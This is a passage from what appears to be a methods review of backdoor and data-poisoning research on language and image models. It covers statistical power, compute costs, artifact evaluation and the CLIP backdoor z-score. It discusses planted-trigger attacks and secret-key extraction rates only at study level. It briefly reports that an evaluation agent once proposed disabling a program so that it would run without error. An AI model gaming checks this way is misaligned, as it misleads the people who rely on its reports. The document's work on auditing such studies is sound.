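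Models that look alike after pretraining can also differ after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 very small models on geometric facts about cities, varying only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities in the same region, and tested it on lines that connected different regions. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models scored 0.30 or more, so a team training three seeds would have had about a 15% chance of getting at least one model that accurate.

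In tiny models trained on artificial data, fine-tuning the same pretrained model again with a new seed usually changed the result much less than starting from a different pretrained model. It is far from certain that this also holds for poisoned language models, but if it does, researchers who pretrain once and repeat only the fine-tuning will underestimate how much an attack's survival varies. This matters because a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive post-training to be useful to an attacker, and matching losses would not show that two models are equally likely to keep it.

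### What can three runs show?

If an attack works in a fraction p of all possible training runs, the chance that it works in three independent runs is p³. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.37, so three successes in three runs give a one-sided 95% lower bound on p of about 37%. The attack might work almost every time or in only two runs out of five.

Three failures in a row are just as inconclusive. If an attack works with probability p in each run, the chance of three failures is (1 − p)³, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.63. An attack that works in 60% of runs would fail all three about 6% of the time, so a defender who sees three failures can't rule out an attack that works more often than not.

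If all n runs succeed, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n). The next table applies this to a 13-billion-parameter model, at the same utilisation and rental prices as before.

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on success rate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $39,000–$50,000 |
| 3 | 37% | $116,000–$149,000 |
| 10 | 74% | $390,000–$500,000 |
| 29 | 90% | $1.1–1.4 million |
| 59 | 95% | $2.3–2.9 million |

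Souly and colleagues' result is stronger than it looks from the row for three runs. They trained 24 models with 250 planted documents across all eight combinations of model and dataset. If all 24 count as successes in repeated trials of the same attack, the lower bound on the success rate rises to 88%. But pooling them assumes that this rate is the same for every model size, which is close to what the experiment was meant to test. For the largest model alone, the bound is still 37%. On the other hand, counting successes ignores how clear they were. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by 50, and the average rises were above 200.

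Comparing two versions of an attack is also difficult with so few runs. Suppose all three runs with 250 documents succeed and all three with 100 fail. If the number of documents made no difference, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. Only one of the 20 possible combinations gives this pattern, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05. Three runs against three can't give a lower p-value, and a single exception would make the result much weaker.

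Attacks that work only some of the time need more runs. The standard error of a measured success rate p over n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 40% over 32 runs, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 57%. Halving the error would take 128 runs. An experiment with 32 runs per condition could easily miss the difference between an attack that works 40% of the time and one that works 50%.

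### Many targets are not many runs

Testing several attacks in the same model saves money. Carlini and colleagues planted pictures for ten labels in their copy of LAION-400M, and the model mislabeled six. Sharing a model is a sensible way to find out whether success depends on the target. But all ten outcomes came from one training run, with one set of initial parameters and one data order. If that run was unusually easy to poison, all ten results would tend to look too good. The attacks could also help or hinder each other, which would not happen if each had its own model.

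The usual correction estimates how many independent trials the results are worth. With k models, m targets in each, and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same model, the effective number is

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When the outcomes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and every target counts as a separate trial. When all targets in a model succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and only the number of models counts. For example, ten targets in each of three models give 30 outcomes, which count as about five and a half independent trials if ρ is 0.5. A study with only one model can't estimate ρ because it has no other model for comparison.

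Adding test prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Souly and colleagues tested each model on 300 prompts, which measures that model well but doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would behave. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares these two sources of error for fine-tuned models. With 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions caused an error of about 3.4 percentage points. The variation between training runs, which more questions would not have reduced, was roughly twice that.

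Training many models on the same target has a similar limitation, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) took into account in *Witches' Brew*. Their attack makes tiny changes to some training images so that a model trained from scratch misclassifies one particular picture. They note that success varies with the picture chosen, and that the same poisoned images may work in one training run and fail in the next. For each experiment on CIFAR-10, a small and widely used image dataset, they therefore chose ten random cases, made one poisoned dataset for each case and trained eight new models on each dataset.

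This gave 80 models per experiment, but Geiping and colleagues calculated the standard error from the ten case averages. In one version of the attack, the success rate was 32.5% with a standard error of 12.3 points. Treating all 80 models as independent would have given a standard error of 5.2 points. The 80 models therefore gave about as much precision as 15 independent trials, because some pictures were easier to attack than others.

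### How cost thins the evidence

For ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, Geiping and colleagues trained one model per poisoned dataset instead of eight. Making the poison took under four hours on a single graphics processor, but each test required training a full image classifier from scratch. With only one model per case, the experiment can't show whether a failure came from a picture that was hard to attack or from an unlucky seed. One of their ImageNet attacks worked in eight of ten cases, or 80%, and the lower bound on the success rate is 49%. The result still shows that the attack can work on a large dataset, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

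The same paper shows how unreliable a single training run can be. Geiping and colleagues used a commercial Google service to train five models on the same poisoned version of ImageNet. The attacker's chosen label was among the top five predictions of every model, but it was the top prediction of only one. A team that paid for one run and counted only the top prediction would most likely have reported that the attack failed.

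Similar compromises are common outside security. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a language model on artificial data first helps it learn. Its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, which by the 6ND rule takes slightly less compute than one 13-billion-parameter run in the poisoning study. The compute budget allowed only one run for most settings, with extra seeds for the setting that mattered most to the conclusions. In that setting, one secondary measure improved with two of the three seeds and got slightly worse with the third. Putting the extra runs there is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but the other settings may not be equally stable.

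### Who has enough computing power?

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Typical respondents could use one to eight graphics processors for days at a time, and better-equipped respondents could use them for weeks. About 85% had no budget for renting computers, and only 10% had access to H100s. Only 17% said they pretrained models, all with less than a billion parameters. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so its percentages may not represent academia as a whole.

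Access to hardware also varied widely. One professor's college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer, while a researcher in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. That many H100s could in principle train all 72 models of the poisoning study in about 18 hours. Eight H100s would take two and a half years, and four A100s, the older chips that many respondents used, would take about 16 years.

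Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how quickly academic machines could train known models. With default settings, training Pythia models took about six times as long as a calculation assuming 100% utilisation predicted. Better settings made it 4.3 times faster on average, without changing the training recipe. These are their estimates for one run of each model with the best settings:

| Pythia model | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
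|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 32 days |

With four A100s, a group could train 29 models of 160 million parameters in about three months. If an attack worked in all 29, the group could estimate that its success rate is above 90% for models of that size. In the same time, the group could train only about half of one model with 6.9 billion parameters. A group with this hardware can study small models thoroughly, but can't also check whether the results hold for larger ones.

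Public computing programmes help, but an experiment of this size needs a large share of a national machine. Souly and colleagues used Baskerville, a publicly funded system at the University of Birmingham, for their experiments on a published Pythia model, which needed less compute. They also acknowledge Isambard-AI, a national system that the UK government funds and the University of Bristol operates. According to the paper's statement of contributions, a researcher affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich designed and conducted the 72 full runs. An independent university team with a typical allocation of a few chips could check the smaller models, but the nine largest runs alone would take eight H100s almost two years.

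## What do papers disclose, and do their released materials work?

In the largest check of materials released with machine learning security papers, only 59 of 744 papers came with code that gave the published results. Olszewski and colleagues collected these papers from the 2013 to 2022 editions of the four leading security conferences, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. They looked for every paper that trained a model and reported its performance, including those that used machine learning as a tool, for example to guess passwords.

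### Ten years of released code

Olszewski and colleagues first recorded what each paper disclosed. Of the 744 papers, 312 gave all of their hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers in a model), 165 gave some and 267 gave none. Descriptions of the training procedure were somewhat better, with 410 complete, 166 partial and 168 missing. About 36% of the papers (269) used data that the researchers had collected but not released, and 243 of these gave no reason. Some teams may have had good privacy or security reasons, but readers can't tell those cases from neglect.

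The team then tried to run the code from the 298 papers that had released any:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code did not run | 166 |
| Code ran, but parameters, files or outputs were missing | 66 |
| Code ran and gave different results | 11 |
| Code ran and gave the claimed results | 59 |

The outcomes add up to 302 because each conference's published counts total one more than its number of papers with code. The discrepancy hardly affects the main result. The 59 successes are about 20% of the papers with code and 8% of all 744 papers, and 56% of the released code did not run at all.

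Only 28% of the projects worked without repairs. Most of the causes were mundane, and the most common was outdated software. Some code from as late as 2022 needed a version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that the standard installer no longer offered. Other projects called functions from files that nobody had uploaded. One had more than 70 files, no instructions and a main program that its authors had disabled. Another paper claimed a performance gain, but its code printed only the word "DONE!".

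Because there were so many projects to test, the team allowed only one hour to set up and debug each, so some of the 166 failures might have worked with more time. They ran everything on an ordinary processor unless the authors specified other hardware. They stopped training any model after 10 hours, even when the authors recommended months, and evaluated it as it was. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

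These limits make the study almost uninformative about web-scale training. A 13-billion-parameter training run by Souly and colleagues would take about 14,000 hours on a single H100, so 10 hours would cover less than 0.1% of it. The study could have tested such a result only if the project included the trained model, and only 17% of projects did.

The 5% tolerance also works poorly for attacks whose success depends on the random seed. Suppose an attack works in two thirds of training runs, and a paper reports two successes in three. Three new runs would give exactly two successes only 44% of the time, and any other number would be far outside the tolerance, so a complete artifact with honestly reported results would fail this test more often than it passed.

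### Unnamed versions and untested models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that they found at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances of these pitfalls that the reviewers found.

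| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details about the model version | 62 | 0 |
| Test data that may also be in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions about models that nobody tested | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs longer than the model can process | 24 | 10 |
| A fixed or unsuitable prompt | 23 | 5 |
| Reliance on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Scraped training data without integrity checks | 20 | 0 |
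| Unvalidated labels from a language model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on the output of other models | at least 10 | 0 |

These counts include partial and probable cases. For example, the reviewers marked 27 papers as probably affected by leaked test data because the test set was online before the model's training data ended. Some pitfalls are also unavoidable when studying a closed commercial model. The survey therefore doesn't show that 72 papers reached wrong conclusions, though it does show that authors rarely warn readers about these problems.

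The most common pitfall was an ambiguous model name. Companies update a model without changing its name, so "GPT-4" can refer to several dated versions, called snapshots. To see whether this matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the January 2024 snapshot in 16.1%. Two teams that both reported testing "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could publish success rates that differed by a factor of 3.5 without either making a mistake.

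Open models have a similar problem because people often run quantised copies, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The original CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code, output the key in 18% to 19% of attempts. Of two 4-bit copies from different distributors, one output it in 15% of attempts and the other in 58%. Quantisation did not always make models easier to attack, as one 2-bit copy of Llama 2 output the key less often than the original. A team that trains a poisoned model and then evaluates a quantised copy should therefore disclose this, since the attack success rate may partly depend on the copy.

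Evertz and colleagues found another common pitfall, which they call the surrogate fallacy, in 34 papers. It occurs when researchers test some models and draw conclusions about others, often larger ones, without checking that the results carry over. Researchers who cannot afford to test the largest models have a clear reason to do this. Any experiment with a proxy model involves the same inference, which is a fallacy when the paper offers no evidence for it.

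### What conferences now require

Security conferences have tightened their rules since Olszewski and colleagues' study. USENIX Security 2026 required authors to share their artifacts at submission or give a convincing reason why they could not. After provisional acceptance, a committee checked that a permanent public copy existed, and a GitHub page did not count as permanent. According to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, papers that failed this check lost their acceptance. Checks that the artifacts worked and that they reproduced the results were optional.

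ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 required an appendix listing every artifact needed to evaluate the paper, and gave authors three days after the submission deadline to put the files online. Authors could leave something out if they justified it, and further evaluation was optional. NDSS and IEEE S&P also made artifact evaluation voluntary. IEEE S&P introduced it only for its 2026 conference, according to Signorello (2025), a member of its evaluation committee, and its call for 2027 still only encourages authors to share their artifacts.

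Two of these rules matter particularly for poisoning research. USENIX recommends storing sensitive artifacts in a restricted repository, where researchers have to request access. A team that considers its planted documents too dangerous to publish could store them there, which would give outsiders a way to attempt a reproduction. Less helpfully, ACM CCS lets authors submit a representative subset if a dataset is too large to host anonymously, and gives one gigabyte as an example. A training set of 260 billion tokens takes up roughly a terabyte, so reviewers might see a thousandth of it.

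Code seems to be easier to find than it was. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani (2026) examined records of 2,268 papers from the same four conferences between 2023 and 2025 and obtained artifacts containing code for 1,388 (61%). Olszewski and colleagues had found code for 40%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the newer one covers all security topics, including some that need no code.

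Machine learning conferences have relied more on questionnaires. NeurIPS, one of the largest, makes authors complete a checklist about whether they disclosed training details, error bars and computing resources. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) points out that authors fill it in themselves, so someone who invented the results could tick every box. A checklist can still remind honest authors to report settings they would otherwise have forgotten, and unreported settings were common in Olszewski and colleagues' sample.

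### What does a badge certify?

Papers that pass artifact evaluation receive badges. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* defines three:

- Available means that the artifact is permanently and publicly accessible.
- Functional means that it works as the paper leads readers to expect, including on other people's machines.
- Reproduced means that the evaluators used it to obtain the paper's main results, within an accepted tolerance.

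The Reproduced badge is the hardest to earn. Of the 114 NDSS 2026 artifacts listed in secartifacts' *Results*, 112 earned the Available badge, 97 Functional and 70 Reproduced. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so a missing badge does not necessarily mean that an artifact failed. In the USENIX Security 2026 results, *Lethe*, a paper about removing backdoors from language models, has only the Available badge, while a paper on membership inference attacks against tokenisers has all three. No reason is listed for the difference.

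Badges describe an artifact at the time of evaluation. Olszewski and colleagues followed the official instructions for 19 papers with badges from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee about 15 of them. For most of the other four, the evaluators had access to files that the public could not open, or software packages had changed since the evaluation.

It is less clear whether artifact evaluation has made authors share more. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in code availability before and after 2020, when USENIX introduced its evaluation committee (p = 0.068). But the other three conferences they studied had no committee during that period, and their test appears to pool all four, so it could easily have missed an effect. The study did not test statistically whether artifacts became more likely to work, although Keita and Homan cite it as showing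 no improvement in that either. It did report that evaluated artifacts seemed to work more often than others.

The main difficulty with web-scale experiments is time. IEEE S&P says an experiment should take evaluators at most one day, and asks for a smaller version, with a justification, of any that takes longer. Finishing one 13-billion-parameter run in a day would take almost 600 H100s. With eight H100s, an evaluator could train about six of Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter models in a day, at 20 tokens per parameter. If the attack worked on those models, the paper could reasonably earn the Reproduced badge, but nobody would have checked the largest models. Readers could not tell from the badge alone which models the evaluators had trained.

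A badge also does not certify that the numbers in the paper came from the released code. Authors could submit working code and report figures from a more favourable run. Evaluators do not routinely check whether an artifact is safe to use, either. Rani's automated scan flagged 611 artifacts for possibly unsafe handling of saved data, which can let a malicious file run commands on the computer that opens it. Many such warnings are harmless in context, but anyone who downloads a backdoored model for testing should open it on an isolated machine.

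### Re-executing part of a run

An outsider who cannot repeat a whole training run may still be able to repeat part of it. Each training step takes the model's parameters θ, the state s of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a batch B of training data, and computes new parameters and a new state:

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, sₜ, Bₜ)

Here U is the update rule, including settings such as the learning rate at step t. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, but the parameters alone are not enough to continue training exactly. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every parameter. If the checkpoint omits them, the second team has to restart them from zero, and its first updates will differ from the originals.

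To check a segment of k steps, an outsider would:

1. load the parameters and optimiser state from step t;
2. use the published data order to rebuild the k batches, and compare their hashes with the published ones;
3. train for k steps with the original code and settings;
4. compare the loss at each step with the original log, and the final parameters with the checkpoint from step t + k.

If the original team divided a 13-billion-parameter run into 1,000 equal segments, checking one would cost only about $40 to $50 at the rental prices used earlier. Storage is the harder problem. At four bytes per number, the parameters and Adam's two averages take up 156 gigabytes per checkpoint, or about 156 terabytes for all the segments. A team could store less by publishing a hash of every checkpoint during training and keeping complete copies of only some. An outsider could then use the hashes to verify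 that the team had not altered those copies afterwards.

If the 250 planted documents in a poisoning experiment are spread at random over 1,000 segments, a randomly chosen segment has a 78% chance of containing none of them. The checker should therefore include segments known to contain planted documents, to confirm that the model trained on the published poison at the recorded steps.

Random checks are still useful for finding undisclosed changes. If a team falsified m out of N segments, a checker who picks c at random has roughly this chance of finding at least one:

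1 − (1 − m/N)ᶜ

With 1,000 segments and ten checks, the chance of detection is 65% if the team falsified 100 segments, but only 1% if it falsified one. This is a serious weakness here because 250 extra planted documents would fill less than 0.2% of one segment, so a team could double the poison count in a single segment and would probably not be caught.

Rounding also makes it harder to prove how a model was trained. It varies across hardware and slightly changes the parameters, so a checker normally has to accept small deviations, and a dishonest team might hide changes within the permitted range. Donaghy and colleagues' training method is slower but bitwise reproducible, so a checker can require an exact match. Even an exact match for every segment would confirm only one run, not how often the attack works with other seeds.

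### Signed records of experiments

Keita and Homan propose a less demanding safeguard that does not require anyone to repeat the computation. They want conferences to require nonrepudiable results, meaning that authors cannot later alter or deny the record of what their program produced. Their tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside the experiment and records hashes of the code, the program's printed output, the reported metrics and the hardware activity. It then hashes the whole record and sends that hash to an independent service, which signs it with a key that the authors never hold. If someone later changes even one character of the record, the signature no longer matches.

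One published record of training a 15-million-parameter model on a consumer graphics card lists the duration (2 hours and 23 minutes), the seed, the final losses and the number of attempts (one, with no failures). The number of attempts could be especially useful in backdoor research. If a team trained ten models near the threshold where the seed decides the outcome, but reported results only for the three that worked, a count of attempts would show that there were seven others.

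Keita and Homan acknowledge that this protection has limits. The tool can't detect runs that the authors carry out without it, and someone who controls the operating system can feed it false information. A dishonest author could also write a program that keeps the processor busy and prints invented numbers. The tool never reads the training data. It can record hashes of the files, which would show whether someone had replaced them later, but the hashes would not reveal whether a supposedly clean file contained extra poison. Still, faking a result would take considerably more work than changing a number in a table. But a signature, like a bitwise match, does not show that the experiment was sound.

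### Can software check the artifacts?

Artifact evaluation depends on volunteers, so several groups have tried to automate it with language models. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, tested their system against Olszewski and colleagues' manual results. (They report that the original team ran 46% of the artifacts, but the original counts give 44%.)

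The system's first stage reads a paper and its instructions and predicts whether the code will run. It approved 124 of 130 papers, and three of the six it rejected had code that worked. In the second stage, an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, tries to install and run the code. It succeeded with 23 (28%) of the 82 artifacts that Olszewski and colleagues had run without repairs. It also reported success for 46 artifacts that they had not run without repairs. Some of those may have been genuine repairs, but during development the agent once proposed disabling an entire program so that it would finish without an error.

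Heye and colleagues report 72% accuracy for the two stages together on 126 papers. However, the code from 74% of those papers did not run out of the box, so always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate. These results only weakly support using this version to filter submissions. Its error logs could still save reviewers time, and a stronger model would probably do better.

More recent figures are higher, but they come from software engineering. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Pradel, 2026) describes an agent that writes scripts to reproduce the results of papers in that field. It successfully produced 44 of 60 scripts, about three times as many as the best simple agent. The benchmark is weak evidence of whether an agent could manage weeks of training on hundreds of chips.

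After the code runs, someone still has to decide what the output proves. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* that badge policies explain what each badge means but give no executable tests for awarding it. They wrote a detailed scoring guide and built an agent that collects evidence for each item. In a study with eight experienced researchers, the agent's reports helped reviewers find the evidence and made them more confident, which is an advantage only if the reports are correct.

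*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examines papers that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, and shows that a successful run can be misleading. Of 104 papers, 59 had publicly available artifacts, and 10 of the 18 that Chen tried to run worked as supplied. Chen then took 30 apparently successful attacks from one large benchmark and repeated them on versions of the software in which the developers had fixed the flaw. In 20 cases, the artifact still reported success. One program was supposed to exploit a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but it passed an invalid value that crashed the fixed version too.

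The cases all came from a single benchmark, so the two-thirds figure may not be typical. But the same mistake is easy to make with backdoors. An automated checker that looked for gibberish without also testing a clean model and trigger-free inputs for comparison could award a badge to an artifact with no backdoor.

### What to report

Few of the failures above required expensive computing to prevent. For a web-scale security experiment, authors should release or report the following, using restricted access where publication would be dangerous:

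- The exact model, tokeniser and checkpoint, and any quantisation used in testing. Two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed by a factor of 3.5 in how often they revealed a secret.
- Every hyperparameter, the learning-rate schedule and the stopping rule, preferably in the file that the training program reads. More than a third of the papers in Olszewski and colleagues' study gave no hyperparameters.
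- A complete software environment with fixed versions, and the number and type of chips. Outdated packages were the most common reason for failure in that study.
- The dataset version, file hashes, processing code, mixture and order of the training data. Olszewski and colleagues describe one paper that cited a dataset with several versions and did not say which it had used.
- The planted documents, their positions in training and the stage at which the authors added them. If the authors withhold the documents, they should say why, as 243 papers with unavailable data did not.
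- Every run, including failures, with its seed. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether three successes came from three attempts or ten.
- The final poisoned models and matching clean ones. Without a trained model, an evaluator with a 10-hour limit has almost nothing to test.
- Training logs and a few pairs of checkpoints with optimiser state, including segments that contain planted documents. A random segment would probably contain none.
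- An evaluation script that produces the paper's tables, along with the raw model outputs and the number of attempts per prompt. A program that prints "DONE!" gives readers nothing to compare.
- Results for the clean model with the trigger and the poisoned model without it. Most of the apparent successes that Chen checked also occurred on software without the flaw.
- The size of model behind each claim, and the evidence for extending it to larger ones. Nearly half the papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed drew conclusions about models they had not adequately tested.
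- A small version of the experiment that runs within a day, with a statement of which claims it can test. This would let readers see what a Reproduced badge covers.
- A permanent archive for all of these files. Two of the artifacts in Chen's study had been online at the first check, but their anonymous links expired before Chen could download them.

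## Can a continuous measurement replace counting successful attacks?

Measuring a backdoor by counting successes takes a lot of compute when each trained model counts as only one success or failure. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, a study of the image model CLIP, Carlini and Terzis (2021) used nearly 10,000 hours of graphics processor time to estimate success rates at just three poison rates. For the rest of the study they switched to a continuous score, which measures how much more alike a model's vectors for different images become when all the images contain the trigger.

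### Training on images and captions

CLIP has one part that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Developers train the two parts together on pairs of images and captions from the web, using a method called contrastive training. At each step, the software takes a batch of pairs (1,024 in this study) and adjusts both parts so that each image's vector becomes more similar to its own caption's vector and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

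The trained model can classify images in two ways. In zero-shot classification, the user writes captions for every possible label, such as "a photo of a cat", and the software picks the label whose captions are most similar to the image. The other way is to train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's vectors for labelled images. Carlini and Terzis trained theirs on 50,000 ImageNet images.

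To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis added a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, to some training images and paired those images with captions that mentioned the attacker's chosen label. The attacker wants the image encoder to learn to give any image with the patch a vector close to those of the captions. But training could also move the captions' vectors towards the patched images, which would not help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions to make this less likely. Even if the image's vector moves as planned, the attacker has no control over the classifier that will later use it.

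### The cost of counting

Carlini and Terzis first tested a simpler attack, which makes a model mislabel one particular picture. They could test several pictures in the same model, so 32 models were enough. Three poisoned images among the 3 million in CC3M produced the attacker's label 40% of the time in zero-shot classification.

Each model could hold only one backdoor, so the experiment required 32 models for each of the three poison rates, or 96 in total. Training each model took about 12 hours on eight GPUs, for a total of about 9,200 GPU-hours. At a poison rate of 0.01% (300 images), the backdoor worked 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. If each model counts as one success or failure, that estimate still has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

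### How the z-score works

Carlini and Terzis called their replacement the backdoor z-score. To compute it for one trained model:

1. Take many pairs of ordinary images and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair. Call the average m₀ and the standard deviation s₀.
2. Add the trigger to every image, compute the similarities again, and call the new average m₁.
3. Subtract the first average from the second and divide by the spread of the ordinary pairs:

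z = (m₁ − m₀) / s₀

In a model trained on data with 0.01% poison, ordinary pairs typically had a similarity of 0.1, and pairs with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe this as a difference of five standard deviations, so s₀ must have been about 0.68 / 5 = 0.136.

The z-score has a ceiling because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. For this model, the ceiling is (1 − 0.1) / 0.136, or about 6.6. Once a backdoor's score is close to that, making the backdoor stronger barely changes the score.

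### Why a continuous score varies less

A yes-or-no result discards information about how close the attack came to succeeding. For example, an image with the trigger might have a similarity of 0.30 to the target caption and 0.31 to a rival caption. The attack fails, but a tiny difference in another training run could make it succeed, even though a continuous score would barely change. Souly and colleagues' perplexity threshold discards similar information.

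The z-score also averages over many pairs of test images. A thousand images form 499,500 pairs, so the average for one model is very stable. But this precision applies only to that model, and Carlini and Terzis still trained eight models for each point on their charts, which took about 770 GPU-hours per point. Their first experiment with the score needed 80 models, instead of the 320 needed to train 32 per setting.

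Their largest models, with about 30 million parameters, had z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9. If that is the range for eight models, the standard error of their average is about 0.1, or 2% of the score. A success rate estimated from eight yes-or-no results would have a standard error of 18 percentage points if the true rate were 50%.

A continuous measurement loses its advantage over counting when training runs end in two distinct states. Models with 5 million parameters sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. If the two scores are equally likely, the average of eight models has a standard error of 0.9, which is 18% of the difference between them. Counting how many of the eight models had a backdoor would be just as precise.

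Researchers can also make counting more informative without training more models. They can add the trigger to thousands of test images and record the share that each model assigns to the target label. Unlike the z-score, this share directly measures how often the attacker achieves their goal. It is less useful for weak backdoors, because it stays near zero until the trigger changes the predicted label of some images.

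*Signal and Noise* provides broader evidence on continuous scores, from ordinary tests of language models. It compared the usual scores, such as the share of exactly correct answers, with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model gives the correct answer, adjusted for length. It judged each measure by dividing the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation in one model's score near the end of training. On the mathematics test Minerva MATH, this ratio was 1.9 for exact answers and 88.6 for bits per byte.

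The same study used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would give the better billion-parameter model. On Minerva MATH, the predictions were right 51% of the time when models were scored on exact answers and 90% when they were scored in bits per byte. However, the paper's formula uses the same measure for the small and large models, so the 90% shows only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones, not that it predicts correct answers. Continuous scores were not always easier to predict. When the study used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, using bits per byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of tests but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on the reading test SQuAD.

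### Variance or standard deviation?

Carlini and Terzis's printed formula divides by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. In their example, this gives 0.68 / 0.136², or about 37, instead of 5. The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake, because all the scores they reported match division by the standard deviation. But a team that implemented it as printed would get a score seven times too high, and might conclude that its own backdoor was much stronger.

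The error can also change which of two models looks more vulnerable. Suppose a second model has a difference of 0.45 between its two averages and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its z-score is 4.5, slightly below the first model's 5. Dividing by the variance gives 45, well above the first model's 37.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* gives the lowest of its three poison rates as 0.0005% in the text, which would be 15 images out of 3 million, but the caption of its results chart starts at 150 images, or 0.005%. The number of images its abstract gives as enough for a backdoor also changed, from 150 in the June 2021 version to 300 in the revised version. A replication should therefore state which version it is testing.

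Success rates have the same problem. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, but in only 50.9% of individual attempts. With a different trigger, the two figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Readers can't convert one figure into the other. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the attack would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was much lower because the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and models.

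Hu and colleagues also had to define what counted as running the command. They searched each output for text that would download the attacker's script and execute it, and did not count outputs that only mentioned the script's address. A language model then judged a sample of the matches and rated 98.5% as working commands for the first trigger and 93.7% for the second. This check helps catch false successes, but it would not find working commands that the search missed.

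### What the cheaper score made possible

Carlini and Terzis used the z-score to study how several features of the attack affected the backdoor:

| Feature | Results |
|---|---|
| Patch position, with 75 poisoned images | Always in the same corner: 2.5. Random positions: almost 0 |
| Dataset size, with 300 poisoned images | Almost constant from 50,000 to 3 million images |
| Dataset size, with 75 poisoned images | High up to 1 million images, lower at 2 and 3 million |
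| Model size | 1 million parameters: no successful backdoor. 5 million: sometimes 0.3, sometimes 5.4. 30 million: 5.1 to 5.9 |
| Patch size | 2 × 2 pixels: no effective backdoor. 4 × 4: some effect. 16 × 16: stronger. Larger: no clear gain |

The result for patch position reversed as the number of poisoned images rose. Above about 300 images, random positions produced the stronger backdoor, which worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image. A study that had enough compute to test only one poison count would have missed the reversal. The comparison is a fairly safe use of the z-score because the model and clean data stayed the same.

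The experiments on dataset size anticipated the later debate about whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset matters more. With 300 poisoned images, the score changed little as the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, which suggests that the number mattered more. With 75 images, however, adding clean data eventually weakened the backdoor. The result for 300 images is also less convincing because the score was near its ceiling and could have stayed almost constant while the attack weakened.

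Z-scores are also difficult to compare across models of different sizes, because a higher score may reflect a narrower spread of similarities among ordinary images. If the trigger raises the average similarity by 0.5 in two models, the z-score is 5 in a model whose ordinary pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 2.5 where it is 0.2. Publishing m₀, m₁ and s₀ separately would let readers check for this. A narrower spread can hardly explain a change from 0.3 to more than 5, but it could matter for smaller differences.

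### Does a high score mean the attack works?

Carlini and Terzis treated the z-score as a direct measure of attack success and labelled their charts of it "attack success rate". Their main evidence was that the more similar two ImageNet images were, the more likely they were to belong to the same class. This relationship was strong, but the images didn't contain the trigger. Sharing a class is also not enough for the attacker, who needs the images to match a particular label.

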